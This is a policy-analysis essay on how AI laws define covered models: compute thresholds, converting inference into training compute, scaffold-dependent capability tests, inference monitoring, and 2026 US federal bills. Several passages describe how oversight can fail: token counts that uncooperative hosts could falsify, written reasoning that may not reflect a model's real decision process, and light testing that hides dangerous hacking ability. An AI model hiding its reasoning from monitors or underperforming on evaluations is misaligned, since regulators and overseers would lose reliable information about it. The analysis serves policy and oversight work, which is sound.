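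*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulators, explains that total inference compute measures how many copies of a model are running and how fast. Those figures help in judging how widely a model's effects might spread, but they don't show how hard a problem it can solve. A cumulative total also never falls, so a developer's oldest models might come under the law just as newer ones overtake them.

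### A lower line for models trained to reason

In February 2025, Ord considered counting inference compute at deployment toward the threshold, but objected that the law would then regulate uses of a model instead of the model itself. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

Ord alternatively proposed adding a second, lower threshold. The law would cover all models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. It would also cover models above the lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, if they had received further training that lets them benefit from large amounts of inference compute.

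This design avoids the problem of units because nobody has to count inference. A developer knows before release whether it has trained a model to reason at length, and customers can't change that afterwards. The gap between the two thresholds is also about the right size. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need roughly 720 times more inference on a task to match one trained with 10^26. If it normally reasons for 30,000 tokens, it would need about 22 million, well within the 50 million that AISI allowed in its hacking exercises.

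Defining which training counts is harder. The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning would be a poor criterion for a legislature, because it doesn't reliably predict how much a model improves. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved enormously from reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, and Ord writes that the model doesn't seem to have improved significantly as a result. Checking whether a model's scores rise when it gets more tokens would be more reliable, but that is a test of capability, and a developer can run it only once the model exists.

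The lower threshold might also make the higher one nearly redundant. Current models reason step by step without being prompted, so most general-purpose models above 10^24 FLOP would probably qualify. By the rough extrapolation from Epoch AI's projections, the rules would cover about 210 notable models by 2027 instead of 30. Ord's design would then burden regulators almost as much as lowering the threshold a hundredfold for everyone.

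Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that training a model to make use of heavy inference can take very little data and compute. A company could therefore download an open-weight model above the lower threshold, add this training and create a covered model. The law would also have to specify whether that company or the original developer is responsible for complying.

Ord's second version, published by GovAI in October 2025, is milder. In February he had written that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach", but he now writes that it complicates the use of thresholds. He adds that regulators need not abandon them, because heavily trained models benefit from inference too, and the most capable models will probably still rely on large amounts of compute. His argument is a good reason to expect the same companies to stay in the lead, but not to ignore models below the threshold.

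The two-line idea appears in both versions, with a warning that it would add complexity and blur a clear boundary. The objection to simple addition appears only in the February version, though the October version contains no answer to it. In October, Ord instead advises regulators not to judge a model by its performance without reasoning tokens. He also suggests thresholds based on capability tested with a large inference budget, which he thinks the EU's law permits and California's does not.

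### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend keeping a single threshold and converting a model's extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. The model would be treated as over the threshold if adding that amount to its actual training compute put it over. For most tasks, they treat 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute as equivalent to about 100 times more training compute.

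To decide what counts as extra, they need a normal level of inference, and they derive it from how developers choose the size of a model. A common practice is to increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters. The example model, for instance, has 20 training tokens for each parameter. With N parameters and that ratio, the usual formulas become:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²
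- inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N

Inference compute per token therefore grows with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have about 9 × 10^10 parameters and use about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the normal level of inference compute for such a model at around 10^11 FLOP. That is about right for one token, but they define inference compute as the amount used for a whole request, and almost every request takes more than one token. A 1,000-token answer from this model uses about 1,800 times their normal level. Under a literal reading of their rule, a model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would exceed California's threshold when it wrote a page of text.

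Their worked example has this problem. In it, a developer raises inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and they multiply the training compute by 100 to get 10^26. (They call the increase 1,000-fold, but it is 10,000-fold. This makes little difference to their result, because they expect most gains to level off anyway.) 10^15 FLOP is enough for only about 5,500 tokens. Many reasoning models use more than that on an ordinary hard question, so the example doesn't describe unusually heavy use.

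A legislature could fix the rule by setting the normal level in tokens per task, but the number it chose would decide which models the law covers. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP uses a million tokens on a task. If the normal level is 1,000 tokens, this is a 1,000-fold increase, and the model counts as 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the normal level is 30,000 tokens, the increase is only 33-fold. By Ord's rule of thumb, that is worth about 12 times more training compute, so the model counts as roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP and stays below California's threshold. Both levels are reasonable, the first for a chatbot from 2023 and the second for a current reasoning model, so regulators would also have to keep revising the figure as models changed.

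The rule would also need to define a task. Ten thousand answers to one question could count as one large task or ten thousand small ones, and repeated sampling would count as heavy inference only under the first definition. Because the conversion rate differs between mathematics and coding, a model's legal status could also depend on which kind of work someone gave it.

Pistillo and Villalobos have two doubts of their own. First, developers may not find heavy inference a practical way to stay under a threshold, because it makes every interaction more expensive, though that cost won't discourage someone who has only one important task. Second, they question enforcement in mathematics and coding, where they think inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. Regulators would then have to watch how people used models trained with as little as 10^22 FLOP. Hundreds of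 models above 10^23 FLOP already existed when they wrote.

### A score built from logarithms

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a smoother version of the same idea. Instead of working out how much inference is extra, a regulator would put both kinds of compute on a logarithmic scale and add them with weights:

- score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With logarithms to base 10, a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score by a, and a tenfold increase in inference compute raises it by b. This solves the problem with simple addition, because the score depends on proportional changes in compute instead of absolute ones.

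They call the metric straightforward but imperfect and don't assign values to a and b. The weights below come from Ord's rule of thumb, 1 for training and 0.7 for inference. The examples use inference compute per task, because a score based on total use would again be higher for more popular models. The larger model in the table is hypothetical, with 10^12 parameters and 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

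| Model and task | Log of training compute | Log of inference compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, 1,000-token answer | 26.0 | 15.3 | 36.7 |
| Example model, 1,000-token answer | 24.1 | 14.3 | 34.1 |
| Example model, 30,000 tokens of reasoning | 24.1 | 15.8 | 35.1 |
| Example model, one agent using 10 million tokens | 24.1 | 18.3 | 36.9 |
| Example model, 1,000 agents using 10 million tokens each | 24.1 | 21.3 | 39.0 |

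If the regulator set the threshold at 36.7, the value for the larger model writing a page of text, the example model would cross it at about 5.5 million tokens per task. A long session with a coding assistant can use nearly that many. The job with 1,000 agents, which barely changed the total under simple addition, would be far above the threshold.

However, small changes in the weights move the crossing point a long way. Ord's later range, in which ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more training compute, implies a weight for inference of between about 0.5 and 1. If the regulator recalculated the line for each weight to match the larger model's page of text, the example model would cross it at about 800,000 tokens with the highest weight and about 100 million with the lowest. The choice of reference task also matters. With a weight of 0.7, the crossing point rises from 5.5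 million tokens to about 165 million if the larger model reasons for 30,000 tokens instead of writing a page.

No single weight for inference compute would be right for all tasks. Extra tokens barely improved performance on the medical questions in HealthBench, so the weight for those should be close to zero, but it should be well above zero for hacking.

The formula also has no upper limit. It implies that a model with 10^10 parameters and only 10^22 FLOP of training compute could match the larger model's score by using about 52 billion tokens on a task. The experiments don't support this. Some weak models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, and even good models usually level off.

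One reason Ellis-Mohr and colleagues prefer compute to benchmark scores is that developers can overfit to benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data. This concern is fair, but it also applies to their metric, because its weights can only be estimated from how benchmark scores respond to training and inference compute. The metric could help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but using it as a legal threshold would invite disputes over small differences in the estimate of b.

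### A limit on speed

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, proposes separate limits for training and inference, so it needs no exchange rate between them. It would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the inference of any one AI system, meaning a set of connected neural networks and other software, at 10^20 FLOP per second. Special hardware in AI chips could help enforce such limits, for example by disabling a chip after a certain amount of inference until an authority renewed its permission.

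Limiting the rate for each connected system deals with a model's popularity quite well. Google's API traffic of 32 billion tokens a minute would take slightly more than 10^20 FLOP per second if the example model handled all of it, but that traffic comes from many customers with unconnected systems.

The cap is far too high to cover the cases that current laws miss. If 1,000 agents each processed 100 tokens a second on the example model, they would use 2 × 10^16 FLOP per second, one five-thousandth of the cap. The essay is about runaway superintelligence, for which a very high cap makes sense. A much lower cap would mainly restrict speed, because an agent could still solve the same problem by working slowly for a month instead of quickly for a day.

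### Who would keep the count

Any threshold that counts inference compute requires someone to measure it. If the count includes customers' use, a developer can't tell in advance whether the law will cover its model. Being able to tell in advance is one of the criteria in California's yearly review.

A law could instead count the largest budget a developer allows its customers. Companies already set such limits. Ansari reports that Anthropic's highest numbered customer tier allowed up to 10 million input tokens a minute as of May 2026. At that rate, one customer could use 10 billion tokens, as many as the 1,000 agents used, in about 17 hours. Limits high enough for a large business also allow very heavy work on one problem, so counting them would put almost every commercial model in the top category.

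The records are also scattered across companies. The company that runs a model knows how many tokens each request used, since it bills for them. But it may not know which requests belong to the same task, especially if a scaffold splits the work among many agents or uses models from two developers. The scaffold's builder knows which requests belong together, but usually not the models' parameter counts, which are needed to convert tokens into FLOP. The cloud company that owns the chips can measure the compute but may not know what it was for.

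*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses part of this problem by proposing that developers count all the compute they use before a system is finished, including queries to other companies' models. Developers often can't find out how much compute a query used, so the paper would let them estimate it from market prices. It also recommends a separate threshold for cost, because the price of a query is on the invoice and an auditor can check it.

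A threshold for spending on each task might work in a similar way for inference, since a start-up knows what it paid even if it doesn't know how many FLOP it used. But prices change quickly, and a company running an open-weight model on its own chips has no invoice for tokens. Ansari cites Casper and colleagues in support of counting training and inference compute together. The only inference their principle includes, though, is inference used in development, such as generating training data. It excludes what customers later use.

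*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud companies estimate how much compute each customer uses and separately determine what kind of work the customer is doing. This is manageable for training because few customers of any cloud company have access to enough chips to train a frontier model. But inference comes in enormous numbers of small requests, many sent automatically, so there is no short list of customers to watch.

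Training may also become harder to tell apart from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari's earlier paper on chips and data centres, finds that regulators can currently distinguish the two by their patterns of computation, but only as long as those patterns remain different. Reinforcement learning already blurs the difference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a training run for a 32-billion-parameter model that used about four times as much compute on inference as on training itself. A cloud company looking only at the chips could easily mistake such a run for a chatbot serving many users.

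Privacy is another obstacle. Ansari thinks that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement would require. Token counts alone reveal fairly little, but grouping requests into tasks or telling chemistry homework from weapons research would probably require examining what customers wrote. Providers don't keep that material for long. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some approved customers can have it retain nothing.

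The user, the company that receives the request and the data centre that processes it may also be in three different countries, so each government might have only part of the record. Ansari adds, in favour of trying anyway, that many countries have no large training clusters to regulate, so the use of AI is the only stage at which they have much influence.

Inference compute is hardest to count for open-weight models, because no provider bills or logs the use when someone runs a model on a private machine. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues see some hope in the possibility that heavy inference may require cloud computers, where a regulator could at least ask who the customer is. But they also expect smaller, more efficient models to move more of this work onto local hardware. A single important task may not need a data centre, although serving millions of people still will.

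### How ready the technology is

In September 2026, Ansari published ratings of twenty mechanisms for governing inference, based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter review of Amazon's. Fifteen of the mechanisms already have a technical basis in commercial products.

| Type of mechanism | In commercial use | Two to three years away | Needs roughly five to ten years of research | Speculative |
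|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | token counts; reasoning-token and cache counts; service region; account identity | classifying the type of work | – | energy use per request |
| Verification | signed tool calls; evaluation reports; source logs; visible reasoning | proof from secure hardware of which model ran | cryptographic proofs of inference; a certificate for each output | – |
| Enforcement | licensing; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; action permissions; sandboxes; off-switches | – | – | – |

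Counting inference seems practical because all four providers already report token counts for each request and separate reasoning tokens from answer tokens. They also report when a model reuses stored results for text it has already processed, which takes less new computation. A regulator that required such records could expect companies to produce them fairly soon.

But any mechanism whose technology is in commercial use gets the top rating, even if it was built for billing and nobody outside the company can check it. Most of the tools that would let an outsider confirm a token count, or which model produced the tokens, aren't ready. Secure hardware that could provide such proof already exists in data centres, but the big providers don't offer it as part of their model services. Cryptographic proofs work for small models but are far too slow for frontier ones.

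Ansari also rates how well each of the 20 mechanisms would hold up against uncooperative users and model hosts with different levels of resources. Thirteen are adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and three against users with the resources of a state. The ratings are lower for hosts. Nine mechanisms are adequate against hosts with few resources and two against hosts with moderate resources. None is adequate against a host with the resources of a state, and only three offer partial protection.

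Neither kind of token counting is rated adequate at any level against an uncooperative host. This is a serious weakness for a compute threshold, because the host would report the figures. Training compute has a similar problem with undeclared runs, but a regulator has to check only a small number of very large training projects, compared with billions of inference requests.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. The scores for uncooperative users and hosts come from reasoning about each mechanism rather than trying to defeat it. These scores are probably more reliable as a ranking than as exact counts.

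Ansari considers basic token counts a main tool for national regulators and for the cloud marketplaces that sell access to models. Ansari gives reasoning-token counts only a supporting role and warns that a system relying mainly on them would be misusing them. A more modest use would be for providers to look more closely when one account runs an exceptionally large job, as banks do with unusual transfers. The provider could then ask the customer about the work or alert a regulator, without changing the model's legal category.

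## Proposals to define coverage by tested capability or by company

A law could cover a model based on what it can do instead of how much compute was used to train it. The EU's capability test already allows this. But nobody can measure a model's capability in isolation. Testers always run a model in some scaffold with some inference budget, and changing either can change the result a lot. A legislature could also avoid measuring models by covering large AI companies instead.

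### What a capability line has to fix

Let P be the share of a set of dangerous tasks that an AI agent completes. P depends on the model, the scaffold and the inference budget, so a law that draws a line at 50% also has to specify the scaffold and the budget. A legislature could write either of these rules:

- the law covers a model if P is at least 50% in a named scaffold with a named budget
- the law covers a model if P is at least 50% in any scaffold, with any budget up to a named maximum

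If the law names a scaffold, different testers should get about the same answer, but that answer becomes outdated when someone builds a better scaffold. A rule that covers any scaffold is closer to what lawmakers want. Testers can show that a model is over the capability threshold by finding one scaffold that gets it there, but they can't be certain that a model is under the threshold, because nobody can try every scaffold.

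For example, suppose a law covers any model that completes at least half of 100 hacking tasks. In AISI's hacking exercises, a run of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Suppose a model in a plain scaffold completes 30% of the tasks at $10 each, each doubling adds 4 percentage points, and a better scaffold adds 15 points at every budget. Going from $10 to $1,000 per task takes about 6.6 doublings, which adds 27 points.

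| Budget per task | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30% | 45% |
| $100 | 43% | 58% |
| $320 | 50% | 65% |
| $1,000 | 57% | 72% |

The weights are the same in every cell. The model crosses the line at $320 a task in the plain scaffold and at about $24 in the better one. A developer that tests at $10 a task and a critic who spends $1,000 can therefore both report honestly, though the developer finds the model well below the line and the critic finds it above. The difference in price between the scaffolds would matter little to a criminal group that expects to make $100,000 from a break-in.

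The figures above $10 are extrapolations, because AISI stopped those runs at 50 million tokens ($10 worth), and $1,000 would buy five billion. The curve might flatten long before that, but runs that stop at $10 can't show whether it does.

Legislators must also choose whether to set the budget in dollars or tokens. If the budget is in dollars and the price of tokens halves, the model reaches the threshold at $160 instead of $320, with no change to its weights. A dollar budget is reasonable if the law is about what an attacker can afford, but a price cut could bring a developer's old model under the law. A token budget would avoid this, but it would slowly become unrealistic as tokens got cheaper.

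### Declaring, testing and logging

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes capability under long reasoning as a joint function of weights and inference configuration. The poster proposes three reforms:

- Providers declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set for a single call to the model. Signed technical specifications and logs would let auditors check the figure.
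- Evaluators run dangerous-capability tests at the largest budget the provider offers, using benchmarks calibrated to several budgets.
- Providers log the model's full reasoning in high-risk applications and show it to auditors on request.

Testing at the largest budget would solve much of the problem in the example. A provider that let customers spend $1,000 on a task could not rely on a test at $10. If the declared budget is a real limit, the provider also has a reason not to understate it, because it could not sell anything above that amount.

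However, the declared figure is per call, and an agent makes many. If a provider declares 64,000 tokens per call and an agent makes 500 calls, the agent uses 32 million tokens on the task, but the declaration would be the same for a chatbot that makes one call. Caparelli Piochi recognises that an agent's task can take hundreds of calls and that testing single calls misses what emerges from the whole series. A limit per task or per account would address that concern better, although a provider often can't tell which calls belong to the same task.

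The poster also states that aggregate inference compute for agents can far exceed a model's training compute. This is plausible for all of a model's users combined, but not for one ordinary task. A task that makes 500 calls of 30,000 tokens each to the example model of 10^11 parameters takes 3 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/400,000 of the model's training compute.

The main example of a capable model below the threshold is DeepSeek-R1. It took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, around a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 is a good example of a frontier-level model that the compute presumption missed, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of inference compute, because o1 also reasons at length. DeepSeek may simply have trained its model more efficiently.

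Logging would help most after something has gone wrong, since investigators could read what the model wrote before it acted. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, which Caparelli Piochi treats as an open research problem. Developers would therefore have to disclose whether they let the model reason in a form people can't read, and whether they reward individual reasoning steps during training, because both practices can make the written record less reliable.

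Caparelli Piochi suggests adopting the reforms as technical annexes to the EU's Code of Practice. None of them needs a research breakthrough, so they could be adopted fairly quickly. But a provider would have no reason to follow the annexes if its model is below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated that model. One of the poster's examples is a hacking agent built on a model below the threshold, with web access and a tool for running code. The annexes would not cover that agent unless the EU brought the model under the rules some other way.

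National AI safety institutes could also adopt the tests in their evaluation protocols, as the poster proposes, and apply them to any model they chose to examine. For open-weight models, which have no provider to enforce a limit, the developer would disclose inference settings in the documentation published with the weights. A regulator could then see what the developer tried, but the disclosure wouldn't limit what anyone else can do with the model.

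### Who would set the terms of the test

The Center for Data Innovation asks Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. CAISI would consult the private sector and follow a set process for updating the definition. The proposal would also help with models that developers make by distilling, pruning or compressing a larger one.

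The proposal doesn't specify a scaffold or an inference budget, so CAISI would have to choose them, and its choices would determine which models the law covers. In the hacking example, CAISI could exempt the model by specifying a simple scaffold and a budget of $100 per task. The companies it consulted would have an interest in a low budget. Still, it is better to leave this decision to a technical agency than to fix it in statute, because the right budget will probably change every year.

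*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes between statutory definitions, which a legislature enacts, and regulatory ones, which an agency issues. Earlier federal bills kept control of the definition with Congress. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes at least every two years. A later Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. It would be hard for Congress to hold a vote each time scaffolds improved.

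An agency would also have to decide when a better scaffold requires a new test. The most useful wording so far is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate frontier developers. Its July text defines a "substantial modification" of a frontier model as a significant change in how the model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include adding a feature, enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for these modifications. It could perhaps include a tenfold rise in the token limit or the addition of a tool for running code.

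This goes further than California's law, which has no test for a "substantially modified version". But the developer would only have to report changes to its own model, and a start-up that builds a scaffold doesn't change how the developer deploys that model.

A regulator could cover other companies' scaffolds by requiring a new test of a model within 30 days after any published scaffold raised its score on a reference benchmark by at least 10 points. Schema would have met that condition, since it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzle games by 82 points. But a benchmark of puzzle games would be a poor guide to hacking ability, and a scaffold that a company kept secret would never trigger a test. Testing every six months regardless would catch some secret improvements late, but only if the evaluators could build scaffolds that worked as well.

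### What the federal bills of 2026 would cover

Congress had several proposals to consider by early December, but none had become law. Most of those with published details use training compute as the starting point for defining coverage.

The Great American AI Act draft would use California's threshold of 10^26 operations and also require a company to have gross revenue above $50 million to be a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The draft leaves out the states' condition that catastrophic harm must come from a single incident, which matters when a model is used heavily in many places. If 1,500 separate break-ins each caused $1 million of damage, the $1.5 billion total might count as a catastrophic risk under the draft, while California's definition would treat each break-in separately.

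A third-party builder that trains no models would fall outside the draft's frontier rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft sets federal rules for developing frontier AI and largely leaves its deployment to the states. A state could still regulate the builder, but it would have to pass a law to do so.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act after seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced it on 23 July. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. It also restores the single-incident condition. But it makes loss of control of a frontier model reportable even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face if the models were above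 the threshold.

The July text lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department must consider better algorithms when it sets the figure, even though these are a reason to lower it. It could therefore conclude that dangerous models had begun to fall below the threshold and have no power to include them. The Center for Data Innovation worries about models on both sides of the threshold, so the power to raise it would address only half of its complaint.

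It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because the bill defines a frontier developer in much the same words as Illinois does. A builder that only adds tools has not trained a model, so it would not meet the definition.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with the revised FRONTIER Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

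The sponsors have described these powers more clearly than the models covered by them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions "frontier models" and "frontier labs" without defining either. If the SAFE AI Act uses the usual definition based on training compute, its stronger tests would not apply to a capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

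| Proposal | What coverage depends on | Could it cover a builder that trains nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | training compute above 10^26 and company revenue above $50 million | no, but states could regulate deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | training compute above 10^26, with heavier duties for larger companies | no |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | "frontier models" and "frontier labs", in the sponsors' words | only if the definition of a lab includes builders |
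| MONITOR Act | "advanced AI models", in Hashim and colleagues' description | only if a scaffold with a model inside counts as a model |

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep to them. CAISI would then face the same problem as in the hacking example. If a company raises its customers' budget from $10 to $1,000 a task and its model's score rises from 30% to 57%, CAISI would have to decide whether the model's capabilities had grown. A limit measured at a fixed budget would not capture the change.

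The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts applied this to a model working in another company's scaffold, the developer would have a financial reason to find out what its customers were building. It might ask customers to describe any large agent systems before selling them access to the model, even if the government did not regulate the companies building those systems.

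The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing makes the amount spent on each test task especially important, because the regulator would be approving the model for everything customers later do with it. If evaluators tested only at $10 a task, the approval would offer little assurance about what the model could do at $1,000.

Some older bills combined compute with capability or used the word "system", but they didn't extend coverage below the compute threshold either. The 2024 bill covered a model only if it had taken more than 10^26 operations to train and was also either broadly capable or designed for work in fields such as biology or hacking. The capability condition could therefore exclude a model above the threshold but never include one below it. The later Senate bill defined an "advanced artificial intelligence system" by the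 operations used to train it, so adding a scaffold would not have changed whether a system met the definition.

### Covering companies instead of models

A law could instead apply to companies above a certain size and require them to manage the risks of everything they develop. Regulators could then tell whom the law covered without counting each model's FLOP or deciding how much reasoning a test should allow. A company can usually tell from its accounts whether it is large enough to be covered, often before it starts a training run.

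The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on company size. Each higher tier has all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The July text measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI-related development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum |
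| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

The bill would require large developers to write and publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they followed it. For very large developers, licensed outside organisations would also assess whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Scott Franklin, one of the original sponsors, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models and spares start-ups, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

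But this still depends on a compute threshold, because a company enters the lowest tier only by training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The company's size then determines how much it must do. Even a very large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so Anthropic's would not have to cover the Claude models it trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

If Congress removed the compute condition and kept the size rules, the law would cover those Claude models and anything else their developer trained. It would also cover some third-party builders. For example, a company that sells a coding agent might earn $600 million over three years and spend $1.2 billion on AI development. The bill's definition of that spending includes fine-tuning, modification and evaluation as well as training, so building a scaffold could plausibly count. The company has no obligations under the July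 text because it has never trained a frontier model, but it would be a large developer under the size rules alone.

That would close more of the gap than any compute threshold, but only for big companies. Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, presumably spends far less than the $1 billion in three years that defines a large developer. A small builder may also be able to buy a lot of capability cheaply, since Anthropic's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, one ten-thousandth of that threshold.

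The size rules alone would also cover companies that pose no catastrophic risk. A retailer might spend $1 billion in three years on software that predicts demand and recommends products. Congress could exclude it by covering only companies that develop general-purpose models or agents, but then officials would need to decide what counts as an agent. That would probably be easier than calculating an exchange rate between inference and training compute.

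A company-based law still needs tests to find out which of a company's products are dangerous, but a weak test would no longer exempt the company. In the hacking example, a large developer would have to manage the model's risks whether the model scored 30% or 57%, and the regulator could ask for another test at a higher budget.

### Testing before anyone knows the result

Developers can reasonably object that they can't know a model's capabilities before they train it, so a capability test comes too late to trigger any duty during training.

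The usual reply is to use training compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, and then test the models above it. This works well for those models, and the EU can cover some of the models below the filter by designating them. US lawmakers could do the same by replacing the 2024 bill's "and" with "or".

Cost is a more serious problem for small models. Suppose an evaluator gives a model five attempts at each of 100 tasks. Excluding staff costs, the test would cost $5,000 in tokens at $10 an attempt, or $500,000 at $1,000 an attempt. Chip rental for a training run of 10^25 FLOP was about $7 million at 2024 prices, so the $500,000 test would add about 7%. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $700,000, it would add 71%, and repeating the test in a second scaffold would bring the total for testing above the cost of training.

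Evaluators could spend less by testing in stages. They might run every task at $1, $3 and $10 to estimate how fast success rises with the budget, then pay for the $1,000 test only if the model might reach the threshold on that trend. The hacking model would go on to the $1,000 test. A model that completed 5% of the tasks at $10 and gained one percentage point each time the budget doubled would reach only about 12% at $1,000, so the evaluators could stop. They would sometimes be wrong, particularly about a model that needs a very large budget before it solves anything.

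Government evaluators also have limited time. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and a developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. The requirement then ensures evaluation before release only if CAISI has the staff and tools to finish in time. Larger inference budgets make the deadline harder to meet, because longer agent runs add to the time as well as the cost of testing. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would instead rely on independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, according to Hashim and colleagues.

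Even a patient evaluator may fail to bring out a model's full ability, because the scaffold is poor or because customers discover a useful trick only after release. A regulator can allow for this by setting the legal threshold below the level it considers dangerous. If builders typically add 15 points after a test and the danger starts at a score of 50%, the threshold should be 35%. A training-compute threshold can include a similar margin, but evaluators can estimate this one from tests on the dangerous tasks themselves. The margin would still be a guess for new kinds of scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 82-point gain on puzzle games suggests that 15 points could be far too small.

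A capability threshold also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly. If a company spends $1,000 a task on testing and finds that its model is dangerous, the law covers that model, but a competitor's equally dangerous model may not be covered if the competitor spends only $10. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that evaluations must be mandatory and independent, and that the government, not the companies, should set the safety standards (ARI, 2026).

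An outside evaluator may not be independent, since a company can choose one that it expects to be lenient. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has some sensible defences against this. An organisation that wanted a licence to assess very large developers would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and get the Commerce Department to approve its benchmarks and methods. The department could refuse a plan that used a tiny inference budget. It would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the organisation had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

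A law could also remove the incentive to test lightly by presuming that a model is over the capability line until its developer shows otherwise, as the EU does for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Applying this presumption to every small model would be harsh, because a university might have to spend $500,000 to prove that its model is harmless.

For models below the filter, a regulator could do the cheap first stage itself. It could buy access to a commercial model like any other customer, or download the weights of an open one, and then run the model in the best public scaffold. At $5,000 a model, testing 200 models would cost $1 million in tokens. The developer wouldn't have to report its training compute first, but the evaluators would need permission to test for dangerous abilities, since providers' ordinary safeguards might block the tasks.
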